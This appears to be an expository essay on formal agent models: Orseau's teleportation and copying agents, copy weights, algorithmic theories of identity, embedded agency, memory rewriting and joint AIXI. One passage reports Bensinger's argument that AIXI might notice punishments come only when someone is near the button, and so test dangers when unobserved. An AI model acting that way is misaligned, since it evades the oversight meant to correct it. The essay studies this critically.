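The hypotheses of AIXIcpy, AIXIsta and AIXIdyn include environments that copy agents, but Orseau expects all three to behave much like ordinary AIXI, because they cannot tell from their observations whether a copy exists. He doesn't prove that they will.

Whether AIXIcpy teleports depends on how much weight it gives each environment. Suppose it considers only the two teleportation environments. Each is certain to produce an agent with the survivor's history, so under Orseau's rule for the probability of a history, their relative weights never change. With R′ = 1, R = 5 and γ = 0.9, teleporting every time is worth 50 in the cut-and-paste environment and about 4.5 in the other, while staying is worth 10 in both. AIXIcpy therefore teleports if the cut-and-paste environment has more than 12% of the weight. It probably has much more than that, since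 its program doesn't need a rule for delayed deletion.

Orseau makes the agents aware of copying by restricting their hypotheses to environments that copy the agent and delete one copy a step later, all with the same known R and R′. These environments differ only in which slots they use, and any computable rule can determine the slots.

Proposition 7 follows because AIMUcpy's value doesn't depend on slot numbers. A given policy therefore has the same value in every environment in the set, and the weighted average equals that value. So AIXIcpy has the same threshold as AIMUcpy, 11R′ at γ = 0.9.

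Orseau describes this as the agent accepting when "the question is presented clearly". But the designers, not the agent, ruled out every hypothesis without copying. The remaining uncertainty is about slot numbers, which AIXIcpy ignores. The proposition confirms that AIXIcpy has AIMUcpy's preferences. It gives no reason to think that an agent could learn about copying from its observations, and the survivors in this environment couldn't.

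### A habit that decides which slot is home

AIXIsta values only rewards received in slot 1, but it can't observe which slot it is in. In some of its hypotheses, the copy that receives the reward appears in slot 1 and the doomed copy appears elsewhere, so teleporting keeps the agent in slot 1. In others, staying moves it out of slot 1.

Proposition 8 sets R equal to R′, so both actions give the same reward. If AIXIsta is forced to follow a fixed computable policy from the first step for long enough, it will keep following that policy forever once it is free to choose.

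Suppose the forced policy is to stay. The argument runs as follows:

1. AIXIsta's formula counts only those hypotheses in which it has been in slot 1 from the beginning. A hypothesis in which staying moves it out at step 50 drops out of the sum at step 50, although the agent observes nothing unusual.
2. As time passes, the hypotheses in which staying will still move it out at some later step have less and less total weight.
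3. One hypothesis keeps the agent in slot 1 for as long as it stays, and puts it in slot 2 the first time it does anything else. This eviction hypothesis always remains in the sum, with the same positive prior weight.
4. Eventually the hypotheses in step 2 have less total weight than the eviction hypothesis. Since both actions pay the same, leaving slot 1 is the only thing the agent can lose. Breaking the habit now risks more than it could gain.

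The same reasoning applies if someone forces the agent to teleport at every step, or at every third step. After 1,000 forced teleportations in the actual environment, AIXIsta is in slot 1,001. But it plans as if it had never left slot 1 and keeps teleporting to remain there.

Orseau takes this to mean that AIXIsta "can learn by habituation what its identity is", and that it keeps to its habits out of a kind of "fear" of the unknown. "Learn" overstates what happens, since the agent has received no information about its slot and its habit has only determined which hypotheses still count. "Fear" is a fair description of the mechanism, which is similar to that of the dogmatic prior.

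Leike and Hutter give the punishing environment almost all the weight, so that its punishments can outweigh large real rewards. The eviction hypothesis can determine the agent's choice even with a tiny weight, but only because R and R′ are equal.

Suppose that 10% of AIXIsta's remaining weight is on hypotheses that would evict it for teleporting, and the rest is on hypotheses that would let it keep slot 1 either way. Teleporting is then worth 0.9R per step to it and staying is worth R′, so it gives up its habit once R is more than about 1.11 times R′. To keep the habit when R = 5R′, it would need more than 80% of the weight on eviction. The proposition doesn't ensure this, so it doesn't show that a habit can persist when teleporting offers a higher reward.

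The proof also doesn't show how long "long enough" is. A program that keeps the agent in slot 1 for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then moves it is only slightly longer than one that keeps it there forever. The first program stays in the sum until step 10¹⁰⁰. The required time is finite but could exceed any realistic lifetime.

### The red and blue rooms

Orseau's slides contain a human version of the problem that is in neither of his papers. You enter a grey room and fall asleep, and an automated process duplicates you during the night. The right copy goes to a red room and the left copy to a blue room. In the morning, the copy in the blue room gets $100,000 and the copy in the red room is painlessly killed. Would you accept?

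In a second version, someone forces you through this on 1,000 nights without payment, and every morning you wake up in the blue room. Do you accept the deal now? Finally, you hear that on night 1,001 the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue room.

*The Multi-slot Framework* gives no answers for people, but we can work out what some of the agents would do. AIMUcpy's answer is the same in every version. One of its two copies dies each time, so it accepts only if $100,000 is worth half its future. It learns nothing from the thousand nights and has no reason to care about the swap.

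After 1,000 mornings in the blue room, ordinary AIXI expects another one. The swap could matter to it, because two hypotheses fit the record equally well. In one, its observations continue with whichever copy goes to the blue room, and in the other, with the left copy. Their predictions first differ on night 1,001, so AIXI's decision depends on their initial weights, which favor the hypothesis with the shorter program.

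Orseau returns to the rooms when he presents identity by habituation. An agent that had come to treat the left side as its own would refuse on night 1,001, even though a copy with all its memories would wake up in the blue room and collect the money. Most people would probably think the swap doesn't matter if the copies are exactly alike. Anyone who takes reassurance from the thousand mornings has to explain what those mornings were evidence of.

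### How much depends on the copy weights

Orseau chose AIMUcpy's equal weights arbitrarily, and the threshold of 11R′ depends heavily on that choice. If the copy in the new slot has weight w and the original has weight 1 − w, the same derivation gives a threshold of R′(1 − wγ)/(w(1 − γ)). The next table compares several rules at γ = 0.9.

| How the agent counts its copies | Accepts when | Accepts R = 5 with R′ = 1? |
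|---|---|---|
| Equal weights at each copying (AIMUcpy) | R > 11R′ | No |
| 9/10 for the new slot, 1/10 for the original | R > 2.11R′ | Yes |
| The average over all copies that exist at each step | R > 2R′ | Yes |
| A weight of 1 for each copy | R > R′ | Yes |
| Only the copy with the lowest reward | Never, if R′ > 0 | No |

If the agent averages over the copies that exist at each step, the survivor regains its full weight as soon as the original disappears, so the agent loses only half of one payment. If each copy instead has a weight of 1, the agent is indifferent to the original's existence, because an original that gets 0 and then vanishes adds nothing to the sum. The sum stays finite here because at most two agents exist at once. This last rule agrees best with Parfit's verdict on the traveller.

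An argument by the philosopher Adam Elga may justify equal weights on grounds other than convenience. In his thought experiment, Dr Evil reads a message saying that someone has made an exact duplicate of him. Elga argues that whoever reads the message should think it equally likely that he is Dr Evil and that he is the duplicate. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) extends the idea to a person who expects to become one of two copies, arguing that she should already assign equal probabilities because both copies will later agree on them.

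This supports equal weights only if AIMUcpy is read as predicting that it will become one of its copies. Elga's principle is also about duplicates who can't tell which one they are, but Orseau's copies can tell immediately, because one has seen 0 and the other has seen R before either can act. The argument needs a moment between the copying and the observation when each copy could ask which one it is. The framework has such a moment, but no agent does anything in it.

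On the other reading, the agent cares about its copies, and the weights are how much it cares about each. *Against Self-Location* (2024) treats a betting problem in this way. Five copies must each place a bet without knowing which copy they are, so none can choose a strategy that favours itself. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet as though they were equally likely to be any of the five. If they care more about copies with greater mass, a different bet may be best. By this reasoning, AIMUcpy's threshold follows from a preference that Orseau wrote into the agent, and another designer could reasonably choose a different one.

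The slot-centred AIMU agents and ordinary AIXI don't use copy weights, so their results depend on other features of the setting.

### Slot numbers and interaction

If the environment displayed the slot number with every observation, AIMUcpy's threshold would stay the same. The slot-centred AIMU agents, which can already work out their slot from their history, would still refuse. AIXI would see the number rise by one with each teleportation, a pattern that is easy to predict and does not affect its reward.

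AIXIsta's behavior would change the most. After the first forced teleportation, the display would show a 2. An agent that cares about slot 1 would then know it had left, so it could no longer form a habit of teleporting because it believed that teleporting kept it in slot 1. It could still form a habit of staying, because it would always see a 1 and learn nothing about where teleporting leads. Of the two habits in the habituation result, only the habit of teleporting therefore depends on hiding the slot number.

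The ban on interaction makes the original's last action irrelevant. Suppose the original could instead use this action to send the survivor an extra reward. Before the copying, AIMUcpy would want the original to send it, because the survivor's rewards are part of AIMUcpy's own future. After the copying, the original would be indifferent, because it counts only the rewards of its own later copies and will have none. All its actions would have value 0, so the tie-breaking rule would choose among them. The agent's plan would no longer match what its copy does, the kind of inconsistency Orseau designed his value functions to avoid. To fix this, a copy would have to count the rewards of its ancestor's other copies as well as those of its own descendants. AIMUsta's copies don't have this problem because they all want rewards in the same slot.

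Interaction would also undermine the proof about AIXI. If the survivor could watch the original for one step before the original was deleted, the survivor's history would differ from any history in the cut-and-paste environment, and Proposition 6 would no longer follow from Proposition 3. AIXI might learn that each teleportation leaves behind something that acts like AIXI and soon vanishes. It would still have received R every time, so it would have little reason to stop teleporting. But its hypotheses might have to include another AIXI, which is the grain-of-truth problem that the ban on interaction avoids.

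## Accounts that ask what a copied agent should expect to see

AIMUcpy's weights can represent how much the agent cares about each copy (the caring reading) or its probability of becoming that copy (the predicting reading). If the agent knows exactly what the environment will do in every slot, it has nothing left to find out under the caring reading, but under the predicting reading it still doesn't know what it will see next.

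### Can a choice show which reading is right?

Both readings use the same formula and so recommend the same action in every environment, which means AIMUcpy's actions can't show which reading is right. The same problem arises for other agents, because choices depend only on probability multiplied by importance. Suppose an agent prefers a reward of 3 for the copy in slot 1 to a reward of 5 for the copy in slot 2. It may think it is twice as likely to become the first copy, and so compare 2/3 × 3 = 2 with 1/3 × 5 = 1.67. Or it may think it is equally likely to become either copy but count the first copy's rewards double, and so compare 1/2 × 2 × 3 = 3 with 1/2 × 5 = 2.5.

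Some choices would at least count against simple prediction. Suppose an agent must choose between two offers. In the first, a fair coin decides whether both its copies get a reward of 1 or both get 0. In the second, one copy gets 1 for certain and the other gets 0. An agent that expects to become either copy with equal probability is indifferent, because it has a 1/2 chance of the reward in both cases. An agent that wants at least one copy to do well prefers the second offer, and an agent that dislikes inequality between its copies prefers the first. AIMUcpy is indifferent, which is consistent with prediction but also with caring about the copies' average reward.

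The earlier case, where the original could send the survivor a gift, gives slightly better evidence. Before the copying, AIMUcpy wants the gift to be sent, but afterwards the original is indifferent. On the predicting reading, the original becomes indifferent because it has found out that it isn't the survivor. On the caring reading, it stops caring about the survivor within one step, although nothing about the survivor has changed. This favours the predicting reading, but only weakly, because Orseau bans interaction and so never had to decide what an agent should do here.

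An outside experiment wouldn't tell a copied agent what to expect either. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The company could scan a thousand patients and ask each simulated person whether they had just woken up from their deathbed. All would say yes, whether the patients had survived or new people with the same memories had replaced them.

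The doctor replies that this is a non-question, because there is a human being now and a computer running a simulation later, and there is no further fact. Müller thinks it absurd that nothing can be said about what the patient should expect, since the patient can go through the procedure and see what happens. Someone who accepts the caring reading could agree with the doctor and still have a reason to pay the company.

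The patient can't always assign equal probabilities to the copies. Müller describes an infinite series of copies, each very slightly less like the original than the one before. Equal probabilities for infinitely many copies can't add up to 1, and there is no obvious copy at which to stop counting.

### The cost of locating an observer

Hutter's demand that a complete theory specify where the observer is suggests a way to give copies unequal weights. Hutter, in *Observer localization in multiverse theories*, calls this addition necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* makes this precise. A complete theory consists of two programs, q and s. Program q generates the world, and program s extracts one observer's stream of observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer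 has seen so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total:

length of q + length of s

On this measure, locating an observer in a remote part of a large universe takes very few bits. Hutter estimates that roughly 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so specifying the Sun's place in a list of them takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion another 33. Hutter considers these bit counts tiny compared with what a better physical theory gains in predictive power.

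For contrast, he considers the string made by joining the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program prints it, and it contains a complete description of any computable universe of finite size. But specifying where our universe's description begins takes about as many bits as the description itself.

When the environment is about to copy an agent, the same q fits the agent's record with two different programs s, one that will follow the copy in slot 1 and one that will follow the copy in slot 2. If these are 40 and 42 bits long, the shorter is selected under Hutter's rule, so the prediction is that the agent will see what slot 1 sees. He notes that one can instead keep every theory that fits, giving shorter ones more weight. The copies then have weights of 4/5 and 1/5, and would have equal weights only if they were equally easy to locate. This method also works for an endless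 series of copies, because the weights have a finite total.

These two bits could make a large difference to AIMUcpy. If the copy in the new slot had a weight of 1/5 at every teleportation, the agent's threshold at γ = 0.9 would rise from 11R′ to 41R′. With a weight of 4/5, it would fall to 3.5R′. But program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, which is as arbitrary as Orseau's weights, so the new weights would still depend on an arbitrary choice.

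Hutter justifies preferring short programs by assuming that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some very large length L. A program of l bits can be extended with about 2^(L−l) different endings that the machine never reads, so short programs account for more of the total. He contrasts this with the assumption that one is equally likely to be any human observer, which requires deciding who counts as an observer. Orseau's slot estimate resembles the second assumption because it counts agents with the same history.

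### A ratio for judging teleporters

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, builds on Hutter's idea to judge whether teleportation amounts to death. He published a first draft in 2014, shortly before Orseau's paper on teleportation, and says that Orseau applied related formulae independently. Leuenberger works with mind-states, each of which encodes the state of a brain at one moment, in enough detail to include its strategy and how much pleasure or suffering it contains.

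He assumes that a universal machine, fed with coin flips, prints a sequence of mind-states, and that the current mind-state a is somewhere in it. The weight of another mind-state b is its expected number of appearances, discounted by position:

w(b | a) = expected value of [ sum over n of γₙ · (1 if the n-th mind-state is b, otherwise 0) ]

Here γₙ is the algorithmic probability of the number n, so positions that are easy to describe count for more. Leuenberger derives that w(b | a) equals 2^(−K(b | a)) up to a constant factor, where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a. He then judges teleportation by the ratio

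expected w(B | A) with teleportation / expected w(B | A) without it

In the top line, A is the traveller's mind-state one day before teleporting and B is the mind-state one day after. In the bottom line, A and B are mind-states of the same traveller, also two days apart, but the traveller has stayed at home. If the ratio is close to 1, teleportation can be an acceptable way to travel. If it is close to 0, Leuenberger considers teleportation equivalent to suicide.

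For example, suppose the shortest program that turns Monday's mind-state into Wednesday's is 1,000 bits long if the traveller stays at home and 1,003 bits long if he teleports on Tuesday. The ratio is then about 2⁻³, or 1/8. If teleporting added 20 bits instead of three, the ratio would be about one in a million.

Leuenberger gives no such figures because K is not computable. He describes finding usable approximations as a "grand challenge". Even exact values of K would determine each weight only up to a constant factor. If that factor could be as large as 8, a difference of three bits would not show whether the true ratio was 1/8 or 1. Leuenberger suggests that researchers could remove the uncertainty by agreeing on one kind of machine, but the verdict on teleportation would then depend partly on a convention.

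Leuenberger's weight combines the two readings of AIMUcpy. He derives it as an expectation about a sequence, but uses it to determine how strongly an agent in mind-state a should value the utility of mind-state b. The two mind-states need not belong to the same person, so he also uses the weights to ask whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. The machine may print mind-states in any order, so b need not come after a, and yesterday's mind-state could have as much weight as tomorrow's. The weight is therefore a poor guide to what the traveller will see next, even if it is a reasonable measure of what he should care about.

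The same method changes how much the number of copies matters. In his simulation argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are almost certainly simulated. Leuenberger instead multiplies the size of each group by the average algorithmic probability of its mind-states, given the physical world. If there are a million simulated minds for every biological one, but a program needs 30 more bits to extract a simulated mind than a biological one, the probability of being simulated is only about 0.1%.

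### A law for the next self state

Müller answers the patient with a general rule for what comes next, based on two postulates. The first is that the theory's claims about an agent's past or future all depend on its current "self state", wherever in the world that state occurs. A self state is an abstract pattern that can describe an agent at a single moment. The second postulate is that another self state always follows, and that each possible next state has the probability a universal method of induction would assign to it.

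In Müller's simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits, x. The next self state is either x0 or x1, and the probability of adding bit b is

M(b | x)

where M is a version of Solomonoff's prior. After n ones in a row, for example, the probability that the next bit is 0 is roughly 1/n for most values of n. Müller treats these probabilities as a law of nature that determines what will happen to you. If some computable process generates your observations, M converges to the probabilities of that process, so Müller's law agrees with ordinary physics in ordinary situations.

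Müller holds that two copies with the same pattern are one self state that occurs in two places, so he rejects the idea that a copied agent is one of the copies but doesn't know which. This rules out the predicting reading in the form Orseau gave it, but the agent can still predict what it will see. The number of copies doesn't directly affect that prediction. If the environment is about to make a million copies that will see red and one that will see green, weighting each copy equally makes red almost certain. Under Müller's rule, the probabilities depend on which colour better continues the regularities in the agent's record.

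In Orseau's environment with delayed deletion, this rule would support AIXI's expectation over AIMUcpy's, because induction extends the survivor's unbroken run of rewards. AIXI's optimism would then be a correct forecast rather than a bias. Müller's second postulate gives every self state a successor, so it also excludes the deleted original that AIMUcpy counts. Müller therefore holds that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the lives of the people in it.

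An agent's experience can therefore differ from what an onlooker sees happen to its copy. Müller imagines someone who watches a simulated person called Charlie and places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Nothing in Charlie's self state makes a rabbit likely, so by Müller's rule she will probably continue to experience her old world. The onlooker will see a simulated figure astonished by the rabbit, but this figure is a very unlikely continuation of Charlie.

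No outside observer can check such a prediction. The bit model is also unrealistic, as Müller acknowledges, because its self states only grow, so an agent never forgets anything. He counts a result as a prediction of the model only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. This removes the arbitrary factor that affects Leuenberger's ratio, but the model may then not predict which of two similar copies an agent should expect to continue as.

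The theory also doesn't determine whether a copy is the same person as the original. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki 2024, revised 2026), an assessment of Müller's framework, corrects Sienicki's earlier claims on this point. The framework treats all physical copies of a self state alike when it predicts what follows. But it contains no lasting persons, so the claim that an uploaded copy is literally the same person would need a separate theory of identity. Sienicki also stresses that the claims about duplicates and simulations are predictions of this theory and not established results.

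### Copying for a shared goal

For some agents, the question of which copy to expect to become doesn't arise. Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023), in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from data packets in an unreliable wireless network, where sending several copies makes it more likely that one will arrive in time. Their agent can copy itself as one of its actions, and it chooses how many copies to make and what each should do first. As in Orseau's framework, the copies then work independently. The total return is

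return = reward of the best copy − costs of all copies

A lost packet adds to the costs and earns nothing. So does a second packet that reaches the destination, unless it does better than the first.

This rule can favour risks that AIMUcpy would avoid. In an example from Wolfe and colleagues, a stable action has an average reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while a noisy action has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 30. A single agent should take the stable action. With two copies, the expected reward of the higher-scoring copy is 11 if both take the stable action, 20 if they take different actions, and 22 if both take the noisy one. AIMUcpy would average the copies' rewards and value these options at 10, 7.5 and 5. The multicopy agent does better by making two copies that both take the noisy action than by making one that takes the stable action, as long as making each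 copy lowers the reward by less than 12.

Another of their test environments has three bridges, one of which, chosen at random, is broken. If we ignore the other hazards, two copies on the same bridge both fail with probability 1/3, but two copies on different bridges can't both fail. On average, two thirds of the copies get across in either case, so AIMUcpy would be indifferent if the two plans were otherwise equally good. The multicopy agent would send its copies over different bridges. We could describe this as a prediction about which copy it will become only by saying that it expects to become whichever copy succeeds.

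## AIMU and AIXI when the agent is part of its environment

The environments in Orseau's multi-slot framework can copy, move and delete agents, but each agent's next action is computed outside the world. The definitions of AIMU and AIXI make the same assumption. The agent affects the world only through its actions, learns about it only from observations, and follows the same policy whatever happens. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls such a player Alexei, uses AIXI as the theoretical model of him, and contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change.

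A real agent would be in Emmy's position, because it would run on a physical machine that other things in the world can damage, rewrite or switch off.

### Can AIXI understand its own hardware?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger argue that AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger presents their case as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and prints observations, and none of them treats AIXI's choices as the output of a chip that a falling anvil could crush. AIXI could therefore learn exactly what its chip looks like and still expect to keep choosing actions after the chip is destroyed. If it has learned that its camera limits what it sees, it might even expect a better view once the camera is smashed.

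Xia suggests training AIXI with small punishments whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as a cliff. Bensinger replies that this teaches AIXI only what its programmers consider dangerous. AIXI might also notice that the punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the punishment button, which would give it a reason to test the cliff when nobody is watching. Small punishments near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

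Xia then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent death. Bensinger objects that a program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then halts is always longer than some program that prints the same things and continues. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the universal mixture already contains programs that stop producing output, which AIXI treats like death. But AIXI still needs evidence linking the anvil to the end of output, and its own past can't contain an example.

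Defenders of AIXI have another reply that doesn't change the prior. Suppose a magnet near the chip swaps the two buttons, so that the robot's arm presses 0 whenever AIXI decides on 1. A world with this rule is still a computable environment. AIXI would wrongly describe it as a world where magnets change what its actions do, but it would predict the results correctly and avoid magnets if they reduced its reward. Engineers could run many such harmless tests, and the simplest law that fits the results might also imply that crushing the chip makes every later action useless. An agent that believed this would avoid anvils even if it expected to keep making choices afterwards, much as people who believe in immaterial souls still look after their bodies.

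This reply works for damage that changes the effects of actions, but not for upgrades. AIXI by definition already chooses the best action, so it can't regard a faster chip as a way to think better. A physical machine could only approximate AIXI, so it could benefit from the faster chip. Bensinger adds that an AIXI could not learn about itself by watching a physically identical AIXI, because neither is among the other's hypotheses.

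AIMU avoids most of these problems because its designers supply μ. If μ gives no reward after the anvil falls, AIMU leaves the anvil alone as long as some other action leads to reward.

### When the environment can rewrite memory

AIMU and AIXI both assume that the agent's record of the past is accurate. Orseau and Ring drop this assumption in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) by letting the environment write the agent's whole memory at every step.

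With unlimited computing power, the agent can detect some false memories. It can compute the action its policy prescribes at each point in the remembered history, and if the record shows a different action, the record is false. But the environment can let the record grow by ten entries, delete the last five and change the last remaining observation. Every remaining action still matches the policy, so the agent notices nothing, however often the environment does this.

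If the agent had a reliable clock, it could detect missing entries in its history. The environment would then have to invent new entries by predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do this to a reward-maximising agent, since in some environments such an agent stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. For example, the environment can easily invent a past for an agent that always pulls lever A. They argue that only a finite number of changes could fool a knowledge-seeking agent, because nothing can consistently predict its actions, but they acknowledge that they have not ruled out systematic ways of transforming its history.

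Altered memory also changes which policy is best. Ordinary AIMU never needs to act at random, because a random choice can't have a higher expected value than the best of its options. But Orseau and Ring construct an environment where every deterministic agent earns nothing. In a version with the two-button box, the environment leaves the agent with only the latest colour in memory after each step. The lamp flashes red at the first two steps, and the environment records which button the agent presses at step 2. From step 3 on, pressing that button gives red again, while pressing the other gives green and a reward of 1.

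A deterministic agent always presses the same button when its memory is "red", so it repeats its choice from step 2 forever and never sees green. An agent that tosses a coin at every step gets green half the time. At γ = 0.9, its expected discounted reward from step 3 on is 5.

An agent that knows this environment can do better than the coin tosser. One such policy is to press 0 with probability 0.7 when the agent remembers red, and always press 1 when it remembers green. The environment will then most likely have recorded button 0. If so, the agent's first press of 1 after step 2 produces a green light, and it keeps pressing 1 and getting green forever. The policy's expected value is about 7.

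AIMU therefore still has a counterpart, the policy with the highest value in μ among those whose action probabilities depend only on the current memory. But the agent can no longer find this policy by choosing the best action at each history, since it doesn't know its history. For example, when its memory is "red", it can't tell whether it is at step 2 or step 200.

An agent that has to learn μ must use its current memory to judge both which environment it is in and how much time has passed. Orseau and Ring propose calculating the probability of that memory in a given environment by adding up the discounted weights of the steps at which the environment would produce it. At γ = 0.9, the probability is 1 if the environment always produces that memory and 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04, if it does so only at the tenth step.

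When the agent's actions affect the environment, this calculation becomes circular. To estimate what it did in the past, the agent needs to know its policy, which it is still trying to choose. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over every possible sequence of past actions. They suspect there may be no canonical way to assign probabilities to these sequences. A copied agent that doesn't know which slot it occupies has a similar problem with place instead of time. Orseau's estimate of the slot also depends on how one chooses to count.

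### An agent that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, moves the whole agent into the environment in two stages. In their 2011 setting, the environment could rewrite the agent's code. The first stage lets it rewrite the agent's memory too, though an outside device still runs the code. The agent can then predict that people will update its code. Orseau and Ring say that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do this even in principle.

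At this first stage, the environment can read the agent's code, so for every program there is an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. Therefore, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the world provides. Write πₜ for the contents, at step t, of the region of the world that holds the agent. The value of the agent is then

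V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = sum over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

and the best agent is

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

Here ρ gives the probability of each possible next state of the region, u is a utility function, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate actions or observations, and it maximizes only over the initial program, not over later choices. Orseau and Ring limit this program to l bits because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

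They illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells, and some pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose a program that does nothing loses its heart with probability 0.1 at each step, while one that dodges gliders loses it with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives the first program a value of about 5.3 and the second about 9.2, even if nothing in the second program represents the heart or the goal of protecting it.

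This formula keeps little of the usual notion of an agent. The agent begins as a definite string of at most l bits, but its boundary with the environment may soon blur or disappear. Its heart might drift away from its original cells. Each later πₜ is just the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, which can be the whole world. Orseau and Ring ask whether the initial program, the utility function or the discount defines the agent's identity, and they leave the question open. Orseau later proposed that an agent's identity depends on how it plans its future, but this doesn't answer the question, because the best program doesn't have to plan at all.

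Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so under the same formula they could count as patterns that the environment computes.

In this framework, ρ can be a single accurate model of the world, although Orseau and Ring call that arguably unrealistic. The counterpart of AIMU is then the best program of at most l bits to place in that known world. If the world were deterministic, a list of moves written in advance that fits in l bits could do as well as any planner.

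To Wyeth and Hutter, this framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The formula ranks programs but doesn't show how a good one would work. Orseau and Ring also acknowledge that we know very little about ρ for our own universe.

### One sequence of actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change that still lets the agent choose its actions. AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the observations, whereas those of their "joint AIXI" predict both, as if one program had printed the whole sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂… They say that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that this obvious idea would fail.

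Let ξ_U be Solomonoff's prior over such sequences. After history h and action a, joint AIXI predicts observation o with probability

ξ_U(hao) / ξ_U(ha)

It then plans in the ordinary way. The weight of each hypothesis ν is now

w(ν | h, a) = w(ν) · ν(ha) / ξ_U(ha)

so the action the agent is considering affects the weights. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choices as evidence, which Ortega's rule for his imitator forbids. Take the two equally weighted programs that illustrated that rule, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for pressing button 1 and of 0.8 and 0.2 for green, and suppose that the button doesn't affect the lamp. AIXI would expect green with probability 0.5 whichever button it pressed. Joint AIXI expects green with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if it presses 1 and 0.26 if it presses 0, so it presses 1.

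This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it is indifferent between the buttons. If joint AIXI's prior treated the agent's policy and the environment as independent, the agent's actions would not be evidence about the environment, and joint AIXI would predict with AIXI's ordinary mixture, up to a constant factor in the weights.

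Wyeth and Hutter prove two negative results about a simple environment where pressing 1 gives a reward of 1 and pressing 0 gives a reward of 0. The first is that, for some endless sequences of presses, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably certain of the next reward. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards, given the presses, falls to zero. For example, if it gave the correct reward a probability of only 0.99 at 1,000 different steps, those steps alone would reduce the probability of the series to about 0.00004.

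The second result is that joint AIXI's mixture does not "dominate" AIXI's, meaning that it does not always assign at least some fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture assigns. AIXI's mixture includes this environment with some fixed weight. If that weight is one in a thousand, the probability that the mixture gives the correct series never falls below one in a thousand, whereas joint AIXI's mixture has no such lower limit. Proofs that AIXI learns to predict its environment rely on domination, so they do not carry over to joint AIXI.

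Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that they always add up to 1 removes part of the problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends. So some of the missing probability in their example stayed on programs that print nothing more, rather than on the wrong reward.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with chance, but have not proved that it doesn't. They also conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's. Perhaps the most important open question is whether joint AIXI would ever fail in practice. The sequences of presses that cause trouble are incomputable, and the theorem treats them as if an adversary chose them. If joint AIXI pressed 1 every time, the full sequence would be all ones, which any universal prior soon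 learns to predict. The theorem shows that there is no general guarantee, but not how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that first turns each joint hypothesis into an ordinary environment and then updates its weight only on observations. Because this mixture dominates the other two, it avoids the failures that Wyeth and Hutter prove, but they do not study the agent that would use it.

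If the agent knows a single μ over actions and observations, there are no weights for an action to change, and the best policy is AIMU's. This requires μ to give every action a nonzero probability. If μ gives probability 1 to the agent pressing button 1, the probability of green after pressing button 0 is 0/0, so the agent can't compare the two buttons.

### An agent that learns its own policy

Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed it to replace most of AIXI's planning with learning. The agent has one mixture over environments ν and another over policies π that it might be following. Let Q(π, ν, h, a) be the value in ν of taking action a now and following π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest

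Q(h, a) = sum over π of ω(π | h) · sum over ν of w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a)

where ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π, which the agent updates by watching what it does.

Suppose the agent knows that lever A gives a reward of 0.5 per step and lever B gives 0.7 on average, and it assigns equal probability to always pulling A and always pulling B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these policies are worth 5 and 7, so the agent expects its future after this step to be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. It therefore values pulling A at 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9 and pulling B at 0.7 + 5.4 = 6.1. It pulls B, which rules out "always A", and from then on it correctly expects 7. AIMU would have expected 7 from the start because it also plans its later pulls.

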